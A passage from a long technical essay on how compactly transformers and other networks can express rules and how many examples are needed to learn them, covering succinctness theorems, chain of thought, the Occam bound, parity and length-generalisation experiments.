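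2. *A grid.* The counter now starts again after its last number. The string becomes a series of rows with 2ᴺ cells each, and the counter gives the column. To compare a cell with the one in the same column of the previous row, attention has to select the most recent block with the same number. It scores each earlier block by how many bits agree, and the rightmost full match wins.
3. *A computation.* Each cell holds a tile, and the network accepts only if the edges of neighbouring tiles match. By a standard construction, each row can represent the tape of a Turing machine at one moment, and the matching edges force every row to follow correctly from the one before.
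4. *A very long count.* The machine writes 2ⁿ zeros and counts upward in binary until all of them are ones. This takes at least 2 to the power 2ⁿ steps, with a row for each. The transformer's size grows only polynomially with n.
5. *The comparison.* If a temporal formula accepts any string, it accepts one whose length is at most exponential in the size of the formula. A formula for this language must therefore be exponentially large in n. A finite automaton that accepts anything accepts a string shorter than its number of states, so it needs more than 2 to the power 2ⁿ states, which is doubly exponential.

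The result for recurrent networks follows from the one for automata. A recurrent network reads one symbol at a time and updates a list of D numbers. If each number has k bits, the network can be in at most 2ᵏᴰ states, so it is a finite automaton. To have enough states for this language, it needs at least 2ⁿ bits of memory, exponentially more than the size of the transformer.

The transformer's advantage over temporal logic comes from the second step. A temporal formula has no short way to refer to "the last place with the same number as here", so it would have to list each of the 2ᴺ columns separately, which is grounding. Attention avoids this because its score compares two numbers without spelling out their possible values. Russell credits the variables of first-order logic with saving space in the same way.

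Bergsträßer and colleagues also proved that any transformer of this kind has an equivalent temporal formula that is at most exponentially larger. The best earlier translation was doubly exponential. They also showed that every temporal formula has an equivalent transformer that is at most polynomially larger and sometimes far smaller.

A small automaton does not guarantee a small equivalent transformer. The best known translation from an automaton to a transformer can increase the size exponentially, and sometimes no translation exists. For example, an automaton with two states can check whether a string of a's has even length, and a recurrent network can do it with one bit of memory. But no transformer with unique-hard attention, whatever its size, can do it for all lengths.

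The same compactness makes transformers hard to check. Bergsträßer and colleagues proved that deciding whether a transformer of this kind accepts at least one string is EXPSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with an exponential amount of memory. Deciding whether two such transformers accept the same strings is equally hard. For deterministic finite automata, both problems take only polynomial time. The results for transformers describe worst cases, which arise because a small network can encode an enormous counter.

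### What the comparison leaves out

For n = 10, the shortest string that the transformer in the proof accepts has more than 10³⁰⁸ symbols, which is too long to exist. The transformer therefore rejects every input that anyone could supply, as would an automaton that rejects everything. The single counter from the first step is a more practical example. With ten bits, a finite automaton needs more than 12,288 states to recognise a language that a small transformer can check.

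Temporal logic and automata are also weak competitors. By Kamp's theorem, which *A Hierarchy of Composition Procedures for Logic-Based Workflow Patterns* (2026) summarises, temporal logic with "since" and "until" can express the same properties of strings as first-order logic with an ordering of positions. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that unique-hard attention transformers without position encodings have the same expressive power. The three differ only in how long their descriptions of a property are, and a first-order formula can be much shorter than its equivalent in temporal logic.

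A simple example is the rule that a string has exactly n positions. *Compiling Existential-Positive Queries to Bounded-Variable Fragments* (2026) recounts Martin Grohe and Nicole Schweikardt's proof that a first-order formula with four variables can express this rule in a length proportional to log n, while any formula with three variables needs a length of at least about √n. For a million positions, log n is about 20 and √n is 1,000. The three-variable bound also applies to temporal logic, because "until" involves only three positions (the present one, a later one, and any position in between), so a temporal formula translates into a three-variable formula of similar length.

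The gap can be far larger. Larry Stockmeyer's 1974 doctoral thesis implies that translating first-order logic on strings into temporal logic can increase the length by more than any fixed tower of exponentials. Bergsträßer and colleagues showed that translating a transformer into temporal logic increases the length at most exponentially. Together, the two results imply that some first-order sentences are shorter than every equivalent transformer of this kind by more than any fixed tower of exponentials. So in the comparison Russell actually made, between first-order logic and a network in one pass, the worst case supports him, although it involves impossibly long strings.

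Even for the languages from the proof, a program is exponentially shorter than the transformer. One program can check the count for every n, and writing n takes only about log₂ n bits. The upper bound of Bergsträßer and colleagues implies that the transformer's size must grow at least as fast as some fixed power of n.

The theorem does refute the broader claim that a network must always be a bulky way to write down a regularity, but only for unique-hard attention, in which each position copies from one other position. Real language models use softmax attention, in which each position takes a weighted average over all the others. Bergsträßer and colleagues leave open how succinct softmax attention is.

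### Depth and loops

The TC⁰ bound assumes a fixed number of layers. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) compares transformers with a standard model of parallel computing in which many machines with limited memory exchange messages in rounds. A few layers of attention can do roughly the work of one round, so about log n layers are enough to decide whether a graph with n points is connected. Computer scientists conjecture that no method in the parallel model can do this in substantially fewer rounds. If so, transformers of reasonable width can't do it in substantially fewer layers either.

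In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) constructed a looped transformer with 17 initial layers, a two-layer block repeated about log₂ n times, and one final layer. Each pass through the block carries out one round of the same repeated squaring that gave the shallow circuit for Go. The block's first layer computes the "and" gates and its second computes the "or" gates.

For the 361 points of a Go board, repeating the block nine times is enough, which makes the network 36 layers deep. It stores weights for only 20 layers, however large the graph is, because every repetition uses the same weights. An ordinary transformer would need separate weights for all 36 layers.

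The construction also needs a long input. Besides a table of which points are joined, the input must include n³ blank tokens as working space. For a Go board, that is 47 million tokens, as many as the "and" gates in one round of squaring. Merrill and Sabharwal calculate that 80 layers could handle graphs with up to 2.1 billion points and call such limits "practically unbounded", but a graph of that size would need about 10²⁸ blank tokens.

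Finite automata are easier to simulate. Each input symbol defines a table that gives the next state for every current state. A layer can combine the tables of two neighbouring symbols into one, and later layers can combine those into tables for four symbols, then eight. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction uses 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers for n symbols, with separate weights for each layer. By this formula, 32 layers are enough for up to 64 symbols and 80 layers for up to 262,144. The introduction to their article gives 107 and 440,000 symbols instead, apparently because it leaves out the rounding.

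Extra width does not have the same effect, because a network with a fixed number of layers stays within TC⁰ if its width grows only polynomially with n. Merrill and Sabharwal tested this contrast by training ordinary transformers to track a running product of permutations of five items, a standard hard case for automata. They gave the networks 100 million sequences of up to 1,024 steps and measured how far into a sequence each network stayed at least 95% accurate.

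In the fitted line, this distance doubled with every 4.8 extra layers, from about 23 steps at 6 layers to about 313 at 24. Doubling the width at 6 layers added only about seven steps. At that rate, a 6-layer model would need a width of about 2⁴⁹ to reach 313 steps, though this extrapolates far beyond the four widths tested. The fits also use the best of several training runs for each size, so they show what training can achieve rather than what it usually does.

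Even logarithmic depth is not enough for linear equations or sets of Horn clauses, unless every problem in P can be solved very fast in parallel, which few experts believe.

### Chain of thought

A language model that writes intermediate text runs the same layers again for every token. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) proves that a transformer can carry out t steps of a Turing machine by writing t tokens.

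Each token records the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction in which it moved. The transformer has no separate copy of the tape, so it must work out the tape's contents from this record. To find the symbol at the machine's current position, it adds up all the past moves to get that position, finds the most recent step at which the machine was there, and reads off what the machine wrote. It finds that step by using attention to match two numbers, much as the succinctness proof matches columns.

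The gain in power depends on how the number of tokens grows with the length of the input:

| Computation allowed | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| One pass, fixed number of layers | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Layers repeated about log n times | Finite automata and graph connection, among others |
| About log n tokens of chain of thought | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| About n tokens | Every finite automaton, and nothing that takes much more than n² time |
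| Polynomially many tokens | Exactly the problems in P |

These constructions assume an idealised form of attention that divides its weight evenly among the best-scoring positions, a slightly modified way of normalising each layer's input, and precision that grows with the length of the text. Kolaitis and Sengupta cite work from 2026 showing that transformers with softmax attention can also simulate any Turing machine if the chain of thought has no length limit.

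Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026) proved in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* that raising the number of chain-of-thought tokens from r to r¹·⁰¹, or to any higher power, lets transformers solve problems they cannot solve with r tokens, as long as r is at least n.

Earlier results implied this only for a jump from r to about r⁹. Le and colleagues extended it to smaller jumps by padding the input with blank symbols, which makes the same number of steps smaller relative to the input's length. If the step from r to r¹·⁰¹ added nothing, padding would show that the step from r¹·⁰¹ to r¹·⁰² added nothing either. Repeating this argument enough times would show that the jump from r to r⁹ added nothing, which contradicts the earlier results.

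Some Turing machines are universal, which means that they can run any program written on their tape. A transformer that simulates one of them has a fixed set of weights and can follow any program in its input, however large the program's unrolled circuit would be. The second premise of Russell's argument then no longer applies to the system as a whole, because the computation is spread over time instead of over gates. However, this requires one pass through the network for every token, and Merrill and Sabharwal note that a polynomial number of passes through a large transformer is probably impractical.

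Recurrent networks have a built-in loop, but they carry only a fixed amount of memory from one step to the next. They too can simulate any Turing machine if their precision is unlimited, but at fixed precision they are finite automata. A transformer with a chain of thought avoids this restriction because it can attend to everything it has written.

### From programs to weights

Some researchers have built compilers that turn a program directly into the weights of a transformer. In *Thinking Like Transformers* (2021), Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav introduced RASP, a language whose basic operations correspond to attention and to calculations at a single position. Tracr, by David Lindner and colleagues (2023), compiles RASP programs into working networks. ALTA, by Peter Shaw and colleagues (2024), adds loops, which it compiles into transformers with repeated layers.

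Bergsträßer and colleagues use a yes-or-no version called Boolean RASP and give rules for converting many of its programs into weights. Simple rules can become very small networks. Take the rule against adjacent pieces on a board with only one row, and write the row as a string of 0s and 1s. The network has to reject any string in which two 1s stand next to each other. Three layers of the kind that Bergsträßer and colleagues define are enough:

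1. In an attention layer, each position copies the value of its left neighbour, adds its own value and subtracts 1.
2. The next layer replaces negative numbers with 0. The result is 1 wherever two 1s meet and 0 everywhere else.
3. In a second attention layer, each position finds the highest value to its left, then subtracts that value and its own from 1. The network accepts the string if the result at the last position is positive.

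Seventeen numbers, each 0, 1 or −1, specify the whole network, apart from the choice of which positions attention may use and how it breaks ties. The same network works for rows of any length. A circuit of two-input gates for a row of a million squares, built like the one for the 8 × 8 board, has 1,999,998 gates.

Kratsios and colleagues compile circuits instead of programs. They replace each gate with a small group of units that computes exactly the same function, including how a digital computer handles numbers too large to represent. Their network for finding shortest paths grows in proportion to the cube of the number of points, and their network for simulating a Turing machine for a limited time grows roughly with the square of that time. They conclude that "no reasoning task lies beyond the reach of neural networks". But the network has about as many units as the circuit has gates,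 so if Russell is right that a concept needs an enormous circuit, this method produces an enormous network.

A rule can also be in the input instead of the weights. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal constructed a transformer that takes a description of a shallow threshold circuit and an input to that circuit, and computes the circuit's output. The transformer's weights do not depend on the circuit, but the description still has to list every gate.

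In all of these constructions, a compiler or a person sets the weights from a known rule, without training. Hard attention is not suited to ordinary training, which improves a network through many small adjustments. A small change in a score usually leaves the same position in first place, so the output stays the same. Shaw and colleagues describe cases in which ALTA can express an algorithm but training on examples does not find it. Bergsträßer and colleagues say the evidence is mixed on whether transformers can learn succinct solutions.

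Even a training method that could find the 17 numbers would need a bias toward them. If no training string has more than 100 symbols, a network that checks only the first 100 positions fits the examples just as well.

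## Whether a longer encoding needs more examples

The third premise is that short rules can be learned from few examples. Russell made this step from length to examples with the single word "hence", and a theorem in learning theory justifies much of it.

### The Occam bound

Anselm Blumer, Andrzej Ehrenfeucht, David Haussler and Manfred Warmuth published the theorem in *Occam's razor* (1987). Suppose a learner has a finite set H of hypotheses, one of which is the true rule, and picks any hypothesis that agrees with all m training examples. The examples and the later test cases come independently from the same source.

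A hypothesis that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of cases agrees with one random example with probability below 1 − ε. It agrees with all m of them with probability below (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| such bad hypotheses, so the chance that any of them survives is below |H| × e^(−εm). To keep this chance below δ, it is enough to have

m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)).

About 2ᴺ hypotheses can be written in N bits, so ln|H| is about 0.69N. With ε and δ both at 0.01, each extra bit adds about 69 examples, so a 1,000-bit hypothesis needs about 70,000 examples and a million-bit hypothesis about 69 million.

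Russell's chess figures fit this pattern. If a page holds 24,000 bits, the formula shows that about 1.7 million examples are enough for one page of rules and 166 billion are enough for 100,000 pages.

The formula contains the length of the description but not the number of gates. The four networks for marking a group of stones in Go make the difference plain, since all of them have 71,478 units. At eight bits per weight, the bound gives:

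| What the designer has fixed | Numbers to learn | Examples that are enough |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours known, weights shared by all points and steps | 7 | about 4,300 |
| Neighbours known, weights shared by points only | 1,386 | about 770,000 |
| Neighbours known, nothing shared | about 500,000 | about 280 million |
| Neighbours unknown, nothing shared | about 52 million | about 29 billion |

So learning a circuit takes many examples when the data have to determine many separate choices, not merely because the circuit is large.

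### Enough examples, or necessary ones

The bound gives a number of examples that is always enough, but far fewer can be enough. Suppose the rule is "answer yes if the input is at least t", where t is a number a million bits long. The bound gives 69 million examples. But a learner can take the smallest input labelled "yes" as its threshold. It then errs only on inputs between t and that example, and about 460 examples make it 99% certain that this gap holds no more than 1% of cases.

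The VC dimension is a better guide than length to how many examples are needed. It is the largest number of inputs that the hypotheses can label in every possible way. For the threshold rule it is 1, because no threshold labels the smaller of two numbers "yes" and the larger "no". *Sharpening Occam's Razor* quotes an upper limit on the examples needed that depends on the VC dimension instead of on |H|, and a lower limit by Ehrenfeucht and colleagues. The VC dimension cannot exceed the number of bits in a hypothesis but can be much lower, so rules with a long encoding don't necessarily need many examples.

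This does not help with neural networks, because their VC dimension is very large. Large image networks can fit random labels, so in the worst case they would generalize badly. Yet they often generalize well from fewer examples than they have weights, and neither version of the bound explains why.

One can refine the bound by giving every hypothesis h a probability P(h) before seeing any data, and replacing ln|H| with ln(1/P(h)). The number of examples needed then depends on the hypothesis the learner chooses, rather than on the longest one it could have chosen. A huge network can therefore learn from few examples if training favours functions with high P and the true rule is one of them.

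### What a network finds simple

In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) measured such a preference in a very small network with seven yes-or-no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one output. Its roughly 2,000 weights take up about 64,000 bits at the usual 32 bits each. But seven inputs have only 128 combinations, so 128 bits are enough to write out any function the network can compute. The size of the weights therefore overstates the function's description length by a factor of about 500.

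They then set the weights at random, up to ten billion times, and counted which functions came up. Some functions came up repeatedly, which almost certainly would not have happened if all 2¹²⁸ were equally likely. A fitted curve implies that the most common function is 39 orders of magnitude more likely than the rarest. The curve gives the most common function a probability of about 1 in 89, which corresponds to a description of six or seven bits. The common functions all had low Lempel-Ziv complexity, which means that a standard kind of compression greatly shortens their tables of outputs. Valle Pérez and colleagues found a similar pattern in a four-layer convolutional network that labelled 1,000 photographs.

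Applying results about random weights to trained networks requires assuming that gradient descent is about equally likely to reach any of the weight settings that fit the data. In 2021 Chris Mingard and colleagues tested this by comparing how often training and random sampling each produce a given function, among networks that fit the same examples. The two frequencies were closely correlated, which suggests that most of the preference for simplicity exists before training starts.

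In 2024 Sanae Lotfi and colleagues applied the compression argument to language models with up to nearly a billion weights, restricting training so that the models would compress extremely well. The compressed models were small enough for the bound to guarantee better predictions than random guessing, and larger models got better guarantees. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a bigger network must be a longer lookup table. But the guarantees cover only average performance on text from the same source as the training text, not the rare cases or longer inputs that Russell has in mind.

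"Simple" also has to mean simple for the network. The theorem behind the work of Valle Pérez and colleagues gives a bound of the form P ≤ 2^(−aK+b), where P is the probability of a function, K is its complexity, and a and b are constants. The bound keeps complex functions rare, but a particular simple function may be rare too, because the theorem sets no lower limit on P. Valle Pérez and colleagues tried several measures of complexity, including the length of the shortest Boolean expression and the sensitivity of the output to a change in the input. All correlated with probability, but they did not always agree with one another.

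Parity takes eight characters in Python, `sum(x)%2`, but by sensitivity it is as complex as a function can be, because changing any one input changes the answer. A rule's shortest descriptions in two general-purpose programming languages differ in length by at most the length of a translator from one to the other. A feedforward network is not a general-purpose language, so a rule that is short in Python need not be common among networks.

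### The price of finding a short program

A learner that writes programs has a different problem, which is finding a short program quickly. The theorem in *Occam's razor* yields an efficient learner only if some fast method produces a nearly shortest hypothesis that fits the data. Raymond Board and Leonard Pitt proved a partial converse in 1990, and *On the equivalence of Occam algorithms* (Keinath-Esmail, 2023) strengthened it. The converse applies to families of rules where adding a list of exceptions to a rule gives another rule in the family. If a fast method can learn such a family, a fast method can also compress its data, so efficient learning is possible for these families exactly when efficient compression is.

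The obvious way to find a short program is to try all programs in order of length. Singhal, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs*, calculate that an alphabet of 128 characters allows about 1.2 × 10²¹ strings of ten characters. Testing them at a billion per second would take 37,000 years. Testing all strings of eight characters, which is long enough for the parity program, would take a little over two years. Each further character adds about 485 examples to the Occam bound but multiplies the number of strings to test by 128.

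Some of these candidates never stop running. In 1973, Leonid Levin described a method that handles this, now called Levin search. It runs in rounds, each with twice as many steps as the last, and gives each program of L bits a fraction 2^(−L) of the steps in a round. If a program of L bits needs t steps to run and check, the search finishes checking it after roughly 2ᴸ × t steps. Levin search is slower than any other method for the same problem by at most a constant factor, but that factor is about 2 to the power of the other method's length in bits, so the guarantee has little practical use.

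Cleverer searches exist for particular kinds of program, but if modern cryptography is secure, no fast search works for every kind. Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*, point out that if training always found the network that fits best, it could learn everything a fast program can compute, including ciphers. For a known cipher with a secret 256-bit key, the Occam bound requires only about 18,000 examples of one output bit, but no efficient method is supposed to be able to find the key from them, whether it adjusts weights or writes programs.

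Learning a rule takes enough examples to single it out, and then a search to find it. Russell's "hence" is about the number of examples. A short program is not automatically easier to find than a network.

### Why gradients say little about parity

Parity is the standard example of something that is much harder for networks to learn than for a program learner. In the learning version, the label records whether an odd number of the inputs in some subset of n inputs are on, and the task is hard because the learner isn't told which subset.

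Each example gives a linear equation with one unknown per input, which is 1 if the input belongs to the subset and 0 if it doesn't. Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, note that slightly more than n random examples are enough to solve for all the unknowns. With 100 inputs, 110 examples are enough to identify the subset more than 99.9% of the time, and solving the equations takes about a million elementary operations. This short rule therefore takes few examples and little search to learn, since there is no need to try all 2¹⁰⁰ subsets.

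Training a network uses the data differently. Each step computes the gradient, which measures how a small change in each weight would affect the average error. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, proved that for parity the gradient is almost the same whichever subset is the secret one.

With squared error, the target function affects the gradient only through its correlation with the derivative of the network's output. Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so their correlation is zero. This makes them perpendicular as vectors, so a derivative of fixed length can't correlate strongly with many of them at once. If G² is the derivative's average squared length, its squared correlations with all 2ⁿ parities add up to at most G². For a randomly chosen parity, the part of the gradient that depends on the target therefore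 has an average squared size of at most G²/2ⁿ.

With 30 inputs, the useful part of the derivative is typically about 1/32,768 of its size. Averaging over B random examples leaves a random error of roughly 1/√B, so each training step needs about a billion examples to distinguish the useful part from the error. With 100 inputs, the useful part is only about one part in 10¹⁵. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer, wide enough to express every parity, and at around 30 inputs they saw no progress beyond guessing in any reasonable time. The result does not depend on the architecture, so a deeper or wider network does not help.

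The argument belongs to the theory of statistical queries, which Michael Kearns introduced in the 1990s. A statistical-query learner can only ask for the average of some quantity over all the examples, and each answer comes with a small error. It needs exponentially many queries to learn parity. *The informativeness of the gradient revisited* (2025) extends the study of gradients to families of functions that are almost pairwise independent, where the target's value on one input gives almost no information about its value on another. The analysis covers gradient methods in general, including Adam and other common optimizers.

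Singhal and colleagues used the statistical-query argument to derive a lower bound on the number of examples needed to learn parities of k inputs out of n. If there are N possible subsets and each example contributes b bits to the gradient, a method that updates one weight at a time needs at least about √N/2ᵇ examples. Dividing by 2ᵇ can make this bound weak. For 10 inputs out of 100, √N is about 4.2 million, but at 16 bits the bound is only about 63 examples, up to a constant factor. The theorem matters more for larger parities or for gradients with very few bits.

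In an experiment on the same problem, they trained a 75-million-weight language model from scratch on 100,000 examples, and it fitted every one. By the Occam bound, any program as short as their reference solution that fits this many examples is at least 99.5% accurate, with a one in ten billion chance that this guarantee fails. The network scored 50.7% on new examples. When each example had 20 inputs instead of 100, it scored 53.9%. There were enough examples for a learner that finds a short program fitting them, but training found a different solution that also fits them.

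### Gradient descent that runs any algorithm

Gradient descent can learn parity with some networks. Abbe and Sandon proved that if any algorithm can learn a family of functions from a reasonable number of examples in a reasonable time, then some network of reasonable size can also learn it by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights after each example.

The network in the proof is very different from one an engineer would build. Its starting weights are chosen so that parts of the network act as a computer and other weights serve as its memory. Each training example triggers an adjustment that writes to this memory in a controlled way and leaves the computing parts unchanged. A correct prediction produces no adjustment, so the construction also feeds in random bits to keep the network from skipping examples. For parity, such a network can carry out the linear algebra.

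The network's designer does not need to know the target function. The starting weights can even encode a procedure that learns everything learnable within a given polynomial limit on time and data. But they must contain a learning algorithm, so the theorem mainly shows that training can be made to execute one. It gives no reason to expect ordinary training from random weights to find one.

The proof also depends on seeing examples one at a time. Abbe and Sandon showed that if each step uses the average over all possible examples, even an exponentially small amount of noise makes parity unlearnable in fewer than 2^(n/10) steps, whatever the starting weights. Averaging mixes together the equations from individual examples, which are informative only when kept separate.

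Abbe and colleagues showed that what training can learn depends on b, the number of examples in a batch, and ρ, the rounding error of the gradient. When bρ is below 1/8, training can imitate any learning algorithm. For a batch of 1,000, this requires 13 bits of precision. When rounding is much coarser, so that b is well above log(n)/ρ², training can do no more than a statistical-query learner. The limit for parity therefore comes from averaging at low precision, not from circuits as such.

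Ordinary training does fail in the expected way. Abbe and Sandon gave a network with three hidden layers 1,000 pictures of a 13 × 13 grid with random black squares, and trained it to tell whether the number of black squares was odd. The network learned the training pictures but did no better than guessing on new ones. Solving linear equations would have found the rule from about 180 pictures.

### Where the search gets cheaper

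Singhal and colleagues tried to learn programs from few examples with a search that takes less computation. They have a pretrained language model read 100 labelled examples and propose up to five Python programs. They then run the programs on another 100 examples and keep the most accurate one. If each proposal is good with probability p, about ln(2/δ)/p proposals are enough. With p at 1% and δ at 0.01, that is 530 proposals, regardless of how many programs of the same length exist.

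With GPT-5 Thinking, this method recovered the parity of 10 secret inputs out of 100 with perfect accuracy, but only when the model could run code while it worked. Without code, the score was 50.4%, presumably because the model had to guess which inputs mattered instead of calculating them. On labels derived from the SHA-256 cryptographic hash function, even the version with code stayed at chance. The search for each task takes little computation partly because that figure leaves out the model's earlier training on vast amounts of text and code, which made its good guesses possible.

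Gradient descent can make the search easier when a partly correct network can be improved step by step. Abbe and Sandon expect natural images to be much easier than parity for this reason. A picture's content is correlated with whether it was taken outdoors, which is correlated with whether the top left pixel is sky blue. A random network can pick up a little of that last correlation, and training can build on it. They expect training to have no such starting point when a network has to tell one large random graph from two separate halves, if all short cycles have been removed, because no small part of the graph is informative.

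The groups of stones in Go probably lie between these extremes. Most groups are short enough that a network can learn a good deal about them from local patterns, so it gets a useful training signal from the start. The signal fades as the remaining errors become rare. If one position in 10,000 contains a group long enough to make a network's shortcut fail, then about 90% of batches of 1,000 positions contain no such group. The number of examples in the Occam bound also grows as the permitted error shrinks. Lowering that error from 1% to 0.01% multiplies the number of examples by a hundred, even for a learner that writes programs.

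## Training experiments on tasks with a known short rule

Researchers who make up a task can know its short rule in advance, and they can often write down weights that compute it. With such weights in hand, they know the network can express the rule, so if training fails, the cause must be something else. Experience of the world also helps little with strings of a's and b's, so such tasks largely remove the head start that Bengio and his co-authors think people have.

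### Longer inputs

In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023), Zhou, Bradley and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on seven simple tasks and tested them on inputs longer than any in training. To predict the results, they tried to write each rule in RASP-L, a restricted form of the transformer language RASP. A RASP-L program has no loops and uses only small whole numbers. It can compare two positions or step to a neighbouring one, but it can't do other arithmetic with positions, such as finding the middle of the input.

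Zhou et al. (2023) conjectured that a transformer will probably handle inputs longer than those it was trained on if a short program in RASP-L, a language made for transformers, computes the rule at every length. The training data must also rule out any shorter program that would fail on longer inputs. This is close to Russell's view that concise rules are learnable, except that the rule has to be concise in RASP-L.

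| Task | Short RASP-L program? | Result on longer inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Count from one number to another | Yes | Trained up to length 60, nearly perfect up to 150 |
| Find the most frequent symbol | Yes | Trained up to length 10, median accuracy of 50% at 60 |
| Copy a string with no repeated symbols | Yes | Trained up to length 40, perfect at 50 |
| Sort numbers | Yes | Trained up to length 35, strong at 50 |
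| Copy a string of two repeating symbols | None found | Fails |
| Add two numbers | None found | No better than chance five tokens beyond training |
| Parity | None found | No better than chance five tokens beyond training |

The same short Python program can copy strings with or without repeated symbols. A transformer can copy a string without repeats by finding the last symbol it wrote in the original string, then writing the symbol that follows it. When symbols repeat, that search finds many matches, so the network has to keep track of its exact position instead. The length of a rule in an ordinary programming language is therefore a poor guide to whether a transformer will learn it.

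Zhou and colleagues also used the conjecture to make the hard tasks easier. For addition, they labelled the digits and reversed the answer, so that 54 + 37 became a5 b4 + a3 b7, with the answer b1 a9. The network could then match digits by their labels and work out each carry from the digit it had just written. Most runs trained on numbers of more than 40 digits added 50-digit numbers perfectly, even when a carry passed through every digit. With the answer in the usual order, the network failed on carries longer than those in training unless the training data contained a balanced mix of carry lengths. For parity, they had the network write a running total, and every run trained on lengths up to 40 was perfect at length 50.

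These successes are modest, since 50 is not far beyond 40, and the people who chose the labels and the running total already knew the algorithm. Failure to find a short program is also weak evidence that none exists. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) argues that a short RASP program does not guarantee that a task is easy to learn, because large networks with random starting weights mix many computations together.

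*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) replaced RASP-L with C-RASP, a language precise enough for proofs. A C-RASP program counts the earlier positions that meet a condition, then adds, subtracts or compares the counts. For example, to check whether "ab" occurs in a string, it marks every b that directly follows an a, counts the marks, and accepts the string if there is at least one. Programs may use information about position only if it concerns a fixed neighbourhood or repeats at regular intervals.

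Their main theorem is about an idealised learner. For each n, the learner sees the right answer for every input up to length n/2. From the transformers that can read n symbols, it picks one that fits all these answers and has nearly the lowest penalty for layers, precision, large weights and attention between distant positions. If a C-RASP program computes the rule, the penalty stays below a bound that doesn't depend on n, and only finitely many algorithms have penalties that low. Each incorrect algorithm among them fails on some input, and once n is large enough, the learner sees the right answer for that input and rules the algorithm out. Beyond some value of n, only correct algorithms remain, so the learner is right on all inputs up to length n.

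Copying arbitrary strings fails this condition. If we cut an input of 2N symbols in half, the transformers that the theorem covers can pass only a number of bits proportional to log N from the first half to the second, because the information they pass consists mostly of counts. But copying a random string of N zeros and ones requires passing N bits.

Huang and colleagues then trained real transformers on 17 regular languages, which are sets of strings that a finite automaton can recognize. The training strings had up to 50 symbols and the test strings up to 150. The transformers generalized on the 13 languages for which C-RASP programs exist and failed on the other four. The researchers used the strings of 51 to 100 symbols to help choose the training settings, so only the strings of more than 100 symbols are a clean test. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*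 (2026) finds the same division in transformers trained on up to 200 symbols and tested on up to 500.

One of the four failures is hard to explain by circuit size. Its rule requires the last symbol other than e to be b. A circuit can read the string from left to right and keep a single signal, which is on if the current symbol is b, or if it is e and the signal was already on. That takes two gates for each symbol after the first, or 298 gates for a string of 150. The task is difficult for the transformer because the symbol it needs may be any distance back, and neither counting symbols nor checking nearby positions will find it. Huang and colleagues also found that C-RASP predicted success much better than circuit complexity did.

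Recurrent networks called LSTMs do well on all 17 languages, so the transformers' four failures don't apply to trained networks in general. In *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024), transformers that repeated their layers more often for harder inputs generalized better than ordinary ones on tasks including copying, parity and addition. With this looping, the short program only has to describe one pass through the loop.

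*Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) describes C-RASP as the most predictive known account of length generalisation, but points out a gap in it. The theorem guarantees success once the training inputs are long enough, but no general method can compute how long they must be. The idealised learner also sees every short input and always finds a nearly optimal network, which real training does not do.

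### Connected points

A rule like the one for connected groups in Go determines which points in a graph can reach one another. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Qilin Ye and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on random graphs of 20 points, with an 8% chance of a direct link between each pair. The networks got almost every new graph of this kind completely right, but almost none when the points formed two separate chains of ten or two separate, fully linked clusters of ten. Neither more layers nor an extensive search for better training settings helped.

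The network had enough layers for these chains. Ye and colleagues proved for a simplified transformer that L layers are enough if no two connected points are more than 3ᴸ steps apart. Each point starts with a list of itself and its direct neighbours, which covers one step. Attention multiplies three copies of the current lists together, so if each copy covers d steps, the result covers up to 3d. Two layers therefore reach nine steps, exactly the length of a chain of ten points. Every L-layer network without negative weights fails on some graph with a path of 3ᴸ + 1 steps, so the limit is tight for such networks. Trained networks of two and three layers, which were free to use negative weights, also became unreliable beyond nine and 27 steps respectively.

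The failure comes from the training data. In the simplified transformer, the learned weights split into two parts. One follows links from neighbour to neighbour, which is the correct algorithm. The other treats two points as connected if both have many links, which is often right in random graphs. When two connected points are too far apart for the network to trace the path, only this shortcut can reduce the error, so training strengthens it. When two points are not connected, the shortcut tends to give the wrong answer, so training weakens it. How much the trained network relies on the shortcut therefore depends on how many examples of each kind are in the training data.

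Ye and colleagues therefore removed all graphs with paths of more than nine steps from the training set. The same two-layer transformer then generalized to the separate chains. Including a small share of longer paths did no harm, but training only on graphs that were too easy did. A one-layer network, which can handle paths of up to three steps, failed on three-step paths if it had trained only on graphs with shorter ones.

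So the network had failed to learn the rule because it had trained on examples too hard for it. The remedy requires somebody who can measure path lengths and therefore already knows the rule. It also doesn't produce a rule for boards of every size, because these transformers have one input for each of the 20 points and can't read a graph with 21. By the same formula, five layers would cover 243 steps, more than the 198 in the winding group of Go stones, if training found the right weights.

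### Far more weights than the rule needs

In Conway's Game of Life, each square of a grid is alive or dead. At every step, a square with exactly three live neighbours becomes or stays alive, one with exactly two stays as it is, and every other square dies or stays dead. In *It's Hard for Neural Networks To Learn the Game of Life*, Springer and Kenyon (2020) wrote down a convolutional network that computes this rule with 25 weights.

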